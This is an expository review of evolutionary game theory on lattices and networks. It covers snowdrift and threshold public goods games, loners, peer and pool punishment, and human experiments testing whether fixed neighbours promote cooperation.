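In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that placing players on a lattice often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. Earlier studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma had suggested that fixed neighbours help cooperators. Hauert's *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004) demonstrates the result with simulations on his website EvoLudo.

The simulations use pairwise games. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 − u and the defector 1 + u, where u, between 0 and 1, measures the cost of cooperating relative to its benefit. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − u. On the lattice, a player's neighbours compete to take over its site. Only neighbours who earn more than the player can succeed, and their probability of success rises with how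 much more they earn.

On a lattice with four neighbours per site and u = 0.5, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 4 × 0.5 = 2. Each defector beside it earns 1.5, so a neighbour may copy it. If the cluster grows into an L of three cooperators, the defector in the inner corner touches two of them and earns 3, while those two earn 2.5 each. That defector has no reason to copy them, so cooperators can extend a line but cannot easily fill in a block.

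By the same count, the corner stays open above u = 0.4, and lone cooperators out-earn their neighbours below u = 0.6. In EvoLudo's simulations, cooperators grow into thin branches, and defectors occupy the gaps between them, where they touch several cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperators survive only in compact clusters.

When the cost of cooperation is high, cooperators can die out on a lattice, although some always survive in a well-mixed population. A rare cooperator in a well-mixed population competes with defectors who meet almost no cooperators and so earn close to nothing. On a lattice it competes with its own neighbours, each of whom earns 1 + u from it. Cooperators face the same problem in the linear game under pairwise comparison.

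The assortment R expresses the effect of thin clusters as a number. If anyone could copy anyone, cooperators in this game would settle at

x = (1 − u + u·R)/(1 − R)

At u = 0.5 this is 50 per cent for R = 0, but 41 per cent for R = −0.1.

In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) extended the comparison to groups of five. He kept the payoff based on s and the changing group-mates of his linear model. He chose three settings in which a well-mixed population would be half cooperators, and one in which it would have none. He also compared three copying rules: birth-death, death-birth, and proportional copying of better earners only.

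| s | r | Well mixed | Lattice, better earners only | Lattice, birth-death | Lattice, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50% | about a third | more than half | more than half |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 50% | about half | more than half | more than half |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 50% | nearly all | more than half | more than half |
| 0.9 | 4.35 | 0 | about a third | 18% | 90% |

At s = 0, only the first contribution has any value. Cooperators on the lattice do worst in this case, and Hauert found that they met fewer other cooperators than they would in random groups. When returns diminish only slightly, cooperators form clusters and benefit from having each other as neighbours, as in the linear game. Spatial structure also helps cooperators in the coordination games, where they can take over from a much smaller initial share.

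According to EvoLudo, the 2004 finding does not depend on whether players update together or one at a time, nor on whether the lattice is square, triangular or hexagonal. A companion page reports the same reduction in cooperation when players cooperate with a certain probability instead of always or never, if they all update at once. But the reduction depends strongly on the copying rule. It is smaller under birth-death updating and almost vanishes under death-birth updating.

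Hauert attributes the advantage of death-birth to the greater distance between rivals. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because birth-death rivals are neighbours, yet cooperators did almost equally well under both rules in the three settings with coexistence. Both rules sometimes let a poor earner reproduce, and random copying creates clumps of players with the same strategy, so the randomness may prevent the thin branches from forming.

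### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

Some goods have no value until enough people contribute. Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, mention a bridge that needs a certain number of supporters. In their model, every member of a group receives r if at least M members cooperate, and nothing otherwise. Cooperators contribute 1 in either case. A contribution therefore changes what the group receives only when exactly M − 1 others contribute. With r = 3, a player gains 2 by contributing in that case and loses 1 by contributing in any other.

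In a well-mixed population, cooperators gain on average when r times the chance of being in that position exceeds 1. For r = 3, which is too low for cooperation in the linear game both in a mixed population and on the square lattice, this gives:

| Minimum number of contributors M | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators must start above | any share | 12% | 38% | 59% | 76% |
| They then settle at | 24% | 41% | 62% | 88% | 100% |

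A stricter requirement leads to more cooperation, but only if more players cooperate at the start. The game combines coordination and coexistence when M is between 2 and 4.

Szolnoki and Perc simulated the game on lattices of up to a million players, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Each player's payoff was summed over all its groups, and strategies spread by pairwise comparison with K = 0.5. With M = 1, a small share of cooperators survived even at extremely low r. At a fixed r/n of 0.6, cooperation was highest at an intermediate M for every group size they tried, from 7 to 25, on both square and triangular lattices.

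They contrast this with well-mixed populations, where the mixture of cooperators and defectors contains more cooperators as M rises. The contrast is weaker than it seems for groups of five, because a well-mixed population that starts with half cooperators also ends up with the most cooperators at M = 3. M = 4 and M = 5 require a larger initial share of cooperators.

The lattice makes a clearer difference in larger groups. With groups of 25, r = 15 and a minimum of M = 17 cooperators, cooperators in a well-mixed population must start at about 53 per cent to survive, so they would die out from an even split. On the lattice, an even split gives an average of 12.5 cooperators per group, but chance puts more than 17 in some groups. Szolnoki and Perc call cooperators active if their group reaches the minimum and inactive otherwise. The inactive ones disappeared quickly, but the active ones survived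 in a few places and then spread until most players cooperated.

At M = 22 almost no group had the minimum number of cooperators at the start, and cooperators died out within about a hundred steps. At M = 2 nearly all cooperators were active, but they had little to gain from clustering because a group with two cooperators already received the full benefit. A moderate share of cooperators remained, scattered among defectors. At M = 17 a defector who invades a cluster can push its group below the minimum, and then no one in the group receives the benefit, including the defector. In the linear game the defector would still receive a share.

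Czárán and Scheuring (2025), in *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, studied the same kind of good with 90,000 players, nine per group, using the single-group payoff and letting neighbours swap places. With M = 4, weaker selection increased cooperation when a contribution cost 0.15 of the benefit and reduced it when the cost was 0.20 or more.

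They attribute the difference to the shape of the clusters. When the cost of cooperation is low, most players cooperate, and stronger selection lets single defectors establish themselves in many more places. When the cost is high, cooperators form small groups that need at least four members to survive. Strong selection removes outlying cooperators and keeps these groups compact, so when a group splits, both parts are large enough to survive. Under weak selection, the groups grow irregular arms, which defectors cut off and eliminate.

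Swapping places harmed cooperators, and at M = 4 with costs above 0.15 they disappeared once there were more than about 0.3 swaps per comparison. Cooperators persist in the table for mixed populations, but in this model players still compete with a neighbour after the shuffling. A cooperator and the defector next to it both have that cooperator in their groups, along with seven other players. If those seven are random, both groups are equally likely to reach the minimum, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by the cost of contributing. In a mixed population with random groups, the defector would not benefit from that cooperator, and the contribution could be decisive for the contributor alone.

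### Pairs and trios with different returns

People often belong to groups of different sizes, and returns may diminish in some and grow in others. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) study a mixture of two-player and three-player games with separate factors, s₂ and s₃. If both factors are below 1 or both are above 1, the mixture behaves like a game with a single group size. If one is below 1 and the other above, the population can have two mixed states at once, one stable and one unstable.

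When a fraction θ of the games have three players, the average gain from cooperating in a large well-mixed population, with c = 1, is

(1 − θ)[(r/2)(1 + (s₂ − 1)x) − 1] + θ[(r/3)(1 + (s₃ − 1)x)² − 1]

With θ = 0.25, s₂ = 0.5, s₃ = 1.8 and r = 2.24, the gain from cooperating is positive when few players cooperate, because the first contribution in a pair more than repays its cost. The gain turns negative at 32 per cent cooperators as returns in pairs diminish, and positive again at 69 per cent, where synergy in trios outweighs the diminishing returns in pairs. A population that starts below 69 per cent cooperators settles at 32 per cent, and one that starts above 69 per cent ends with only cooperators. Rare cooperators can therefore spread, unlike in an ordinary coordination game, but not to the whole population.

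In the example, this narrow region runs from r = 2.19 to r = 2.25. Below it, a population of cooperators can no longer resist defectors, and above it, the lower state disappears and cooperation jumps to 100 per cent. Llabrés and colleagues found that the region shrinks as three-player games become more common, and gives way to regions where the population ends up with either all defectors or all cooperators.

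Llabrés and colleagues then simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs, where each player took part in an average of six pairs and two trios. They used s₂ = 0.5 and s₃ = 1.5, for which a mixed population moves smoothly from all defectors at r = 2.18 to all cooperators at r = 2.67. When everyone belonged to the same number of pairs and trios, the results closely followed those of the mixed population. They attribute this to the pairwise comparison update rule. They report that Sheng and colleagues found that hypergraphs promote cooperation more than mixed populations do under death-birth updating and weak selection.

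On scale-free hypergraphs, which have hubs, cooperation began at lower r and sometimes jumped abruptly, and over a range of r the outcome depended on the starting state. The initial cooperators, 5 per cent of the population, took over at a much lower r than in the mixed population if they started on the hubs, and at a higher r if they started on the least connected players. Cooperators also did better when the same players were hubs for both pairs and trios.

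Players in these simulations add up their earnings from all their games. Whether players added or averaged their earnings mattered a good deal in the linear game, but Llabrés and colleagues did not vary this, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the benefit would remain if hubs averaged theirs.

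## Abstaining and punishing as further options

In the games described so far, every player had to take part, and the only way to respond to a defector was to stop contributing. Other models let players stay out of the game and receive a small fixed payoff, or give up some of their own payoff to reduce a defector's.

### Staying out of the game

An abstainer, which most papers call a loner, stays out of the game and receives a fixed income σ whatever the others do. If m players take part and i of them cooperate, each participant receives r·i·c/m from the pool. A participant with nobody to play with also receives σ. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) places σ between zero, which each player earns in a group of only defectors, and (r − 1)c, which each earns in a group of only cooperators.

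These payoffs produce a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. When most players cooperate, defectors earn the most. As defectors become common, the pool is nearly empty and abstainers do better. When most players abstain, the few cooperators who meet play in small groups and earn more than the abstainers' payoff σ.

At r = 3, a contributor gets back 60 cents for each dollar in a group of five but $1.50 in a pair. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, cooperation becomes profitable once the typical group has fewer than r members. Cooperators can then earn more on average than defectors, as they did in the two groups of ten.

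Suppose that groups of n form at random in a large well-mixed population, that a fraction z of players abstain, and that c = 1. A participant's average gain from defecting is then

P_D − P_C = 1 + (r − 1)z^(n−1) − (r/n)(1 + z + z² + … + z^(n−1))

The first term, 1, is the contribution a defector keeps. The middle term corrects for the case in which everyone else abstains and there is no game. The last term is the average return on a player's own contribution, which rises as groups shrink. With n = 5 and r = 3, defectors earn more than cooperators when fewer than 46 per cent of players abstain, and cooperators earn more when the share is higher.

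If r is 2 or less, defectors always earn more than cooperators, because even in a pair a player gets back no more from its own contribution than it put in. So the whole population ends up abstaining. If r is above 2, there is one mixture in which all three strategies earn σ, and cooperators make up σ/(r − 1) of its participants. For σ = 1 and r = 3, 46 per cent of players abstain and the rest are split equally between cooperators and defectors.

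If a population starts from any mixture of cooperators, defectors and abstainers other than the equilibrium, it circles the equilibrium without approaching it. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes that a certain quantity stays constant along each path, so the size of the swings depends on the starting mixture. Change is slowest when almost everyone abstains, because a rare cooperator seldom finds a partner and usually earns the abstainers' payoff σ.

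In the long run, the cycles leave players no better off on average than if they all abstained. Under the replicator equation, the share of abstainers grows at a rate equal to σ, the payoff for abstaining, minus the average payoff. That share returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the average payoff over the cycle must be σ. This is still more than the zero players would end up with if they all had to play.

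### Travelling waves on the lattice

On a lattice, the three strategies can persist while their overall shares stay roughly constant. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) contrasts this with well-mixed populations, where the shares oscillate. Each part of the lattice still goes through the cycle, but different parts are at different stages.

The payoffs of a pair of cooperators show how the cycle starts. With σ = 1, r = 3, groups of five and the single-group payoff, a pair surrounded by defectors earns 0.2 each, while the defectors beside them earn 0.6. A pair surrounded by abstainers earns 2 each, twice the abstainers' income, so their neighbours copy them. Cooperators therefore spread into areas of abstainers while defectors invade them from behind. Once the defectors have replaced their cooperating neighbours, they earn little among themselves, and abstainers replace them in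 turn. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005) describes the result as waves that travel across the lattice.

According to Hauert and Szabó, abstainers protect cooperators by occupying places that defectors could otherwise take at the edge of a cooperator cluster, and by reducing the number of participants, sometimes so far that a contributor recovers its contribution even if no one else contributes.

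Szabó and Hauert simulated this game with σ = 1, K = 0.1 and the single-group payoff. Only abstainers survive below r = 2, where even full cooperation gives a payoff below σ. All three strategies coexist between r = 2 and r = 4.60, and above that abstainers disappear. Without the option to abstain, cooperators need an r of 4.526 to survive, which is only slightly below the value at which abstainers disappear. While all three strategies coexist, the share of cooperators changes much less with r than the shares of defectors and abstainers.

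As r falls toward 2, defectors become very rare, and cooperators and abstainers each approach half the population. The typical size of the regions they occupy grows in proportion to 1/(r − 2). The few remaining defectors keep the balance by breaking up the cooperators' regions, which lets abstainers back in. On a small lattice, the defectors easily die out by chance, and then cooperators take over everywhere. If the abstainers die out by chance instead, EvoLudo reports that cooperators can often still survive beside defectors, but at a substantially lower share than with even a tiny fraction of abstainers.

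The protection is greater in larger groups. Hauert and Szabó compared the game with and without abstainers at σ = 0.8:

| Players in a group | Cooperators survive above, everyone must play | Cooperators survive above, players may abstain | Abstainers disappear above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (eight neighbours) | 1.735 | 1.8 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 3.15 |
| 9 | 3.265 | 2.03 | 3.7 |

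Abstaining lowers the survival threshold by an amount that grows steadily with group size, reaching more than 1.2 in groups of nine. Hauert and Szabó conclude that groups of seven benefit most because they list a reduction of 1.35 for that size, but the thresholds they report, 2.75 and 1.8, differ by only 0.95. Abstaining does not change the takeover threshold, because abstainers have already died out by the time r is high enough for cooperators to eliminate defectors.

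In pairs, when σ is 0.8, the option to abstain raises the threshold for cooperation from r = 1.735 to 1.8, because nobody gains from cooperating when r is below 1 + σ. All three strategies coexist between 1.8 and 1.87, but average earnings there fall below 0.8, so players would earn more if everyone abstained and took the fixed income. Hauert and Szabó add that abstaining can widen the range of cooperation in pairs if σ is smaller. In larger groups, average earnings stay close to σ throughout the range of coexistence, well above what players earn there when nobody can abstain.

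Whether the shares of each strategy stay steady also depends on the network. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert studied the pairwise game on square lattices and on random networks with the same number of neighbours. The lattice produced self-organising patterns, whereas the random networks produced oscillations that died down, continued or grew, depending on the temptation to defect. This is probably because random links connect distant parts of the network, so they go through the cycle together. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that cooperators survive on the square lattice however great the temptation.

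### Peer punishment and second-order free-riders

Punishment acts on defectors directly, but it is costly. Under peer punishment, a punisher contributes to the pool and also pays to fine each defector it meets. A cooperator that does not punish is a second-order free-rider, because it benefits when punishers deter defectors but does not share the cost.

In a well-mixed population, cooperators who do not punish earn more than punishers as long as there are defectors to punish. They replace the punishers, and defectors then spread among them. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) tests whether a square lattice changes this, using groups of five, the all-groups payoff and K = 0.5. In each group, a defector pays a quarter of the full fine for each punisher among its four group-mates, and a punisher pays a quarter of the full cost of punishing for each defector in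 the group.

Fines reduce defectors' payoffs most where they would otherwise earn the most. A lone defector among punishers pays the full fine in all five of its groups, while each neighbour shares only two groups with it and pays a total of half the full cost of punishing. At r = 3.8, the defector would earn 15.2 without punishment and each neighbour 12.48. A fine of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1 reduce these payoffs to 12.2 and 12.43, so the defector earns less than its neighbours. A lone punisher among defectors pays the full cost in all five of its groups, so punishers also need to form clusters.

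In the simulations at r = 3.8 and a cost of 0.1, punishers abruptly replaced second-order free-riders as the fine increased. With further increases, defectors declined gradually and died out at a fine of about 0.326, or about a third of a contribution.

Punishers win because they seldom compete directly with second-order free-riders, who contribute but do not punish. At the start, defectors spread almost everywhere and leave small islands of contributors. Inside an island nobody needs punishing, so both kinds of contributor earn the same and copy each other at random. Because the islands are small, each soon consists of one kind only. If the fine is high enough, islands of punishers then gain ground from defectors, while islands of non-punishers lose ground to them and disappear.

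If defectors die out early, this mechanism stops. Both kinds of contributor then earn the same everywhere, and large regions of each change only very slowly. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* reports that rare mutations overcame this problem in simulations with 60 per cent punishers and 40 per cent other cooperators. When players switched to a random strategy with a probability of one in a million, an occasional defector appeared and spread among the non-punishing cooperators. Punishers then displaced the defectors and took over far sooner than without mutations. At mutation rates of about one in a hundred or higher, however, so many defectors appeared inside the clusters that defectors took over almost the whole population.

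Defectors can also punish other defectors. Helbing and colleagues found that punishing defectors can survive at r = 3.8 if punishing costs less than 0.095. They exploit cooperators but also protect them from ordinary defectors, and cooperators and punishing defectors can spread together. Large fines harm punishing defectors because they also fine one another. At a cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors return when the fine exceeds about 2.2, and punishing defectors vanish when it exceeds about 3.9, leaving the population as it would be without punishment.

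When all four strategies compete, defectors who punish usually die out quickly. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, found that they coexist with cooperators who punish in a small range of conditions where the cost of punishing is low. At r = 3.5, the cost must be below 0.013.

Some defectors may punish cooperators. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) shows that other defectors free-ride by leaving this punishment to them. Near punishing cooperators, defectors who don't punish do better than those who do. In one simulation at r = 3, with a fine of 0.8 and a punishment cost of 0.36, only punishing cooperators remained at the end.

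Punishers can also adjust how much they punish. In *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation*, conditional punishers impose larger fines when more of their group-mates also punish. The study finds that they can displace second-order free-riders at smaller fines than players who always punish at full strength.

### How large a fine is needed

Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of peer punishment with their theory for group games on regular networks. Since neighbourhoods alone do not help cooperators under weak selection and pairwise comparison, any benefit must come from punishment. Let a be the cost of punishing one defector. Defectors die out from any starting mixture that includes punishers if the fine exceeds

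(n/3)(c − r·c/n + k·a) − a

With four neighbours, r = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.7, this is 4.63. No fine has this effect in a large well-mixed population, because a rare punisher gives up payoff to fine the defectors in its groups, while almost none of the defectors it competes with have met a punisher. On a network, the punisher competes with its neighbours, and it fines the defectors among them in the groups they share.

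Below 4.63, punishers must start with a large enough share to defeat defectors. The following shares are for populations of punishers and defectors only, with the same r and cost:

| Fine per punisher | Punishers needed, well mixed | Punishers needed, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | no share is enough |
| 0.7 | 57% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% |
| 5 | 14% | any share |

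Fines below 0.9 therefore work worse with neighbourhoods than without them, and fines above 0.9 work better. Once defectors are gone, punishers and non-punishing cooperators earn the same and can coexist. With a fine of 5, defectors cannot return to the network as long as punishers make up more than about 2.4 per cent of the population.

Wang and colleagues charge each defector the full fine for every punisher in its group, whereas Helbing and colleagues divide both fine and cost by four. A fine of 4.63 is therefore 18.5 on Helbing and colleagues' scale. Even on the same scale, the formula gives much larger fines than the simulations. At r = 3.8 and a cost of 0.1 on Helbing and colleagues' scale, it gives about 2.2, compared with 0.326 in the simulation. Selection in the simulation is much stronger, which makes clusters of punishers more effective. The weak-selection theory predicts the same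 kinds of outcome, but it does not accurately predict the fines needed when players respond strongly to payoffs.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Under pool punishment, punishers pay into a fund in advance, as taxpayers do for a police force, and they pay the same amount whether or not there are defectors to punish. Second-order free-riders therefore always earn more than punishers in the same surroundings, so punishers are no longer safe from them even in regions where everyone contributes.

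Szolnoki and colleagues simulated this form of punishment on the square lattice at K = 0.5. A punisher pays the cost in each of its five groups. A defector pays the fine in every group that contains at least one punisher, however many there are. At r = 2 and low noise, the fine that punishers need to defeat defectors rises by about 1.25 for every unit of cost. A straight border between the two gives the same ratio, because a defector at the border pays the fine in four of its groups while a punisher pays the cost in all five, so the fine must rise by 5/4 for each extra unit of cost.

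Second-order free-riders return when fines are large enough. Large fines reduce the number of defectors, who would otherwise eliminate the free-riders, and the free-riders then invade the punishers. Defectors invade the free-riders and punishers invade the defectors, so all three strategies persist in another rock-paper-scissors cycle. As the fine increases, with r = 2 and a cost of 0.01, the lattice goes from defectors alone to a mixture of defectors and punishers, then to punishers alone, and finally to this cycle. Further increases in the fine then reduce the share of punishers.

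Peer punishment can always eliminate defectors in these lattice simulations if the fine is large enough, but pool punishment cannot. At r = 3.8, for example, pool punishers die out when the cost of punishing is too high. Well-mixed populations are even less favourable to pool punishment. Szolnoki and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pool punishers prevailed over peer punishers only if they also fined second-order free-riders. On the lattice, pool punishment can persist without such fines. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) reports that punishers can do more than persist if second-order free-riders disappear and fines and returns are large enough.

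Simulations on small lattices can be misleading. At r = 2, a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, only punishers survived on a lattice of 390 × 390 players with a random start. When Szolnoki and colleagues started with large blocks of each strategy, all three survived in the cycle. They then placed the two outcomes side by side, and the cycle took over the region of punishers. A random start leads reliably to the cycle only on lattices with more than 1,500 players on each side.

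Wang and colleagues' theory also predicts a cycle under weak selection when the fine for pool punishment exceeds

(n/2)(c − r·c/n + a)

where a is now the payment to the fund in each game. With r = 3, four neighbours and a payment of 0.7, the threshold is 2.75. This is lower than the 4.63 for peer punishment, but it buys less, because defectors keep returning. In a well-mixed population, the same theory finds that defectors eventually take over whatever the fine.

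## People, microbes and learning programs as players

The lattice models assume that players see what their neighbours earn and tend to copy those who earn more. People may respond to something else, such as whether their neighbours cooperated in the last round. Microbes don't copy their neighbours, but well-fed cells divide more often and their offspring settle nearby, which has much the same effect. Many learning programs adjust their behaviour using only their own rewards.

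### How people change strategy

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 students into groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined. In each of 25 rounds, a student either cooperated with all four neighbours or defected against all of them. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. A defector earned €0.40 from a cooperator, who got nothing. In 15 groups everyone kept the same neighbours. In the other ten, the students moved to random new positions every round, which breaks up any clusters.

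About 70 per cent of the students cooperated in the first round of both versions, and cooperation then declined at about the same rate in each. Keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

The simplest copying rule, in which a player adopts the strategy of the best earner among itself and its neighbours, matched 62 per cent of decisions at the start, only 12 points more than a coin toss between the two strategies would. Traulsen and colleagues describe the first decisions as about three-quarters random choice and one-quarter copying. The random share falls by about 4 per cent of its current value each round, to about 30 per cent in round 25.

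People also switched strategy when all their neighbours were playing the same strategy as they were. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time, though there were only 45 such cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated in 25 per cent of 1,400 cases. Both rates are far above the 1 per cent that let defectors overrun the lattice in the simulations of punishment with mutations. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who switch at random this often, the level of cooperation was almost the same whether neighbours stayed fixed or were reshuffled.

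Payoffs had some influence. Students were more likely to switch to the other strategy the more a neighbour using it had earned, and cooperators switched more readily than defectors. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the 400 students' decisions and concluded that the students changed strategy consistently whether or not their neighbours stayed the same.

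### Networks that made no difference

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, used an actual common pool. They recruited people online to play ten rounds in networks of 24, where everyone had five neighbours. In each round, players received 10 points, chose how many to contribute, and earned a return only from the contributions in their own neighbourhood, as under the single-group payoff. They tested five networks, ranging from four separate, fully connected groups of six to a random network in which hardly any of a player's neighbours were linked to one another.

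In 23 games, contributions fell along nearly the same path on all five networks, with no significant difference in any round. To find out why, Suri and Watts replaced four of the 24 players with programs that always contributed either everything or nothing. Almost every person had exactly one of these programs as a neighbour. People contributed more beside a program that contributed everything and less beside one that contributed nothing, so they did respond to their neighbours. Links among the neighbours made their contributions more alike, but this lowered contributions as readily as it raised them.

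In 20 further games, the four generous programs sat in two adjacent pairs. People next to two of them contributed more than people next to none but less than people next to one, which suggests that very generous neighbours encourage free-riding. People two steps away contributed slightly less than they did in games without programs, so the increase did not spread beyond direct neighbours.

Suri and Watts contrast their result with earlier theory, which expected clustered networks to help, but it agrees with the weak-selection theory of death-birth copying. Under the single-group payoff the game is a set of pairwise games, whose threshold depends on how many neighbours players have and hardly at all on whether those neighbours are linked to each other. The experiment also had no version with reshuffled neighbours, so it compares kinds of network and does not test whether fixed neighbours help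 at all.

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and another 604 on a network with hubs, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent along nearly identical curves on both networks, although hubs help cooperators in several of the models.

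The same people also played 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time. Cooperation started near 30 per cent in these rounds. This low start may be partly due to experience, since the participants played the two versions one after the other.

Participants' individual decisions may explain why the network mattered so little. Many participants were what researchers call moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they responded little to their neighbours' behaviour, or were even slightly less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had done so. Participants could see each neighbour's earnings, but differences in earnings did not predict what anyone did next.

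*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this result by simulating players who behave as people did in an earlier lattice experiment, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010). In a mixture of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators, a network neither helps nor harms cooperation compared with a well-mixed population.

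### When fixed neighbours did help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that most earlier experiments had used games in which theory does not predict that network structure will promote cooperation. They tested the rule that cooperation requires the benefit-to-cost ratio β/γ to exceed the number of neighbours k. Their players sat on a ring and, in each round, either did nothing or paid 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour a fixed benefit.

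Rand and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the program reshuffled positions every round. In the second, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online, with two, four or six neighbours and ratios of 2, 4 or 6. Each combination was run in four sessions. Where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperators clustered and cooperation stabilised. Otherwise, cooperators did not cluster and cooperation kept declining. When positions were reshuffled, cooperation declined even where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

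The next table compares the experiments. The required ratio comes from Chen's formula for finite populations. That formula does not apply to the network with hubs, so the required ratio there is the average number of neighbours.

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | β/γ in the game | β/γ required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 | fixed neighbours no better than reshuffled |
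| Suri and Watts | 24 | 5 | 2.67 | 7.9 | contributions decline on every network |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | fixed neighbours no better than reshuffled |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | decline to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 604 | 3.1 on average | 5.67 | about 3.1 | decline to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, students | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | stable; declines when reshuffled |
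| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2.2, 5.5 or 10.9 | stable only where β/γ exceeds k |

The ratio of 5.67 divides an average benefit by an average cost, because the payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 do not split into a fixed benefit and a fixed cost. A cooperating neighbour is worth 7 to a cooperator and 10 to a defector, so the average benefit is 8.5. Cooperating gives up 3 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, so the average cost is 1.5.

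The first three experiments fall well short of the required ratio, so they do not contradict the rule, but the large Spanish experiment does. Rand and colleagues point out that it had only one run on each network and that its participants were high-school students who may have experimented more. Both objections are fair, but neither explains why two very different networks produced the same curve.

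In the online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched at random to defection 14.1 per cent of the time when the benefit-to-cost ratio was too low and 5.1 per cent when it was high enough. Rand and colleagues suggest that the very high rate among the 400 students was a sensible response to a game that did not favour cooperation. Random switching also raises the required ratio, and in a large population a rate of 5.1 per cent raises it from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four. All the favourable games in the online experiment still met this higher requirement.

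### Copying or reciprocating

The rule β/γ > k comes from a model of players who copy better earners, and the evidence that people do this is weak. Rand and colleagues offer another reason the rule might work. When the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour already receives more than it pays. People willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would then keep cooperating in small clusters. On the 4 × 4 lattice, by contrast, a cooperator needed two cooperating neighbours to earn more than it would if everyone defected.

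This explanation also fails for the Spanish experiment. Cooperation fell there even though nobody could earn less than zero, which is what everyone earned if all defected.

*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) proposes that fixed ties help because they let neighbours reciprocate. People who will meet again have a reason to cooperate now, and reshuffling removes it. Rand and colleagues had already argued in 2014 that repeated meetings alone are not enough, because cooperation had declined in earlier experiments that also kept the same neighbours together. But reciprocity, too, should work better when benefits are larger and when people have fewer neighbours, since retaliation then hurts fewer innocent people. The ring experiments therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

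If reciprocity matters, people should do better when they can treat each neighbour differently. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* notes an experiment on fixed networks in which this happened. None of the experiments in the table let people treat neighbours differently.

Perc and colleagues raise a broader difficulty with experiments that recreate a model's payoffs. Participants can work out for themselves which choices earn them more, so their cooperation shows that a mechanism can work under those payoffs, but not that it sustains cooperation in daily life.

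### Changing partners and larger groups

People who can choose their neighbours cooperate more reliably than people who can't. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could often change their links, and failed when they could rarely do so. Players dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. According to Perc and colleagues, the gain comes mostly from defectors, who try cooperating to attract partners even when their current neighbours defect.

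*Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025) describes games in which six players start with five random links among them and can later form or cut links. A cooperator pays 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. This benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 is above the average of 1.67 neighbours, so even the starting network would favour cooperation by the simple form of the rule. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (2026) relates how long people take to decide to whether they later cooperate and how they change their links.

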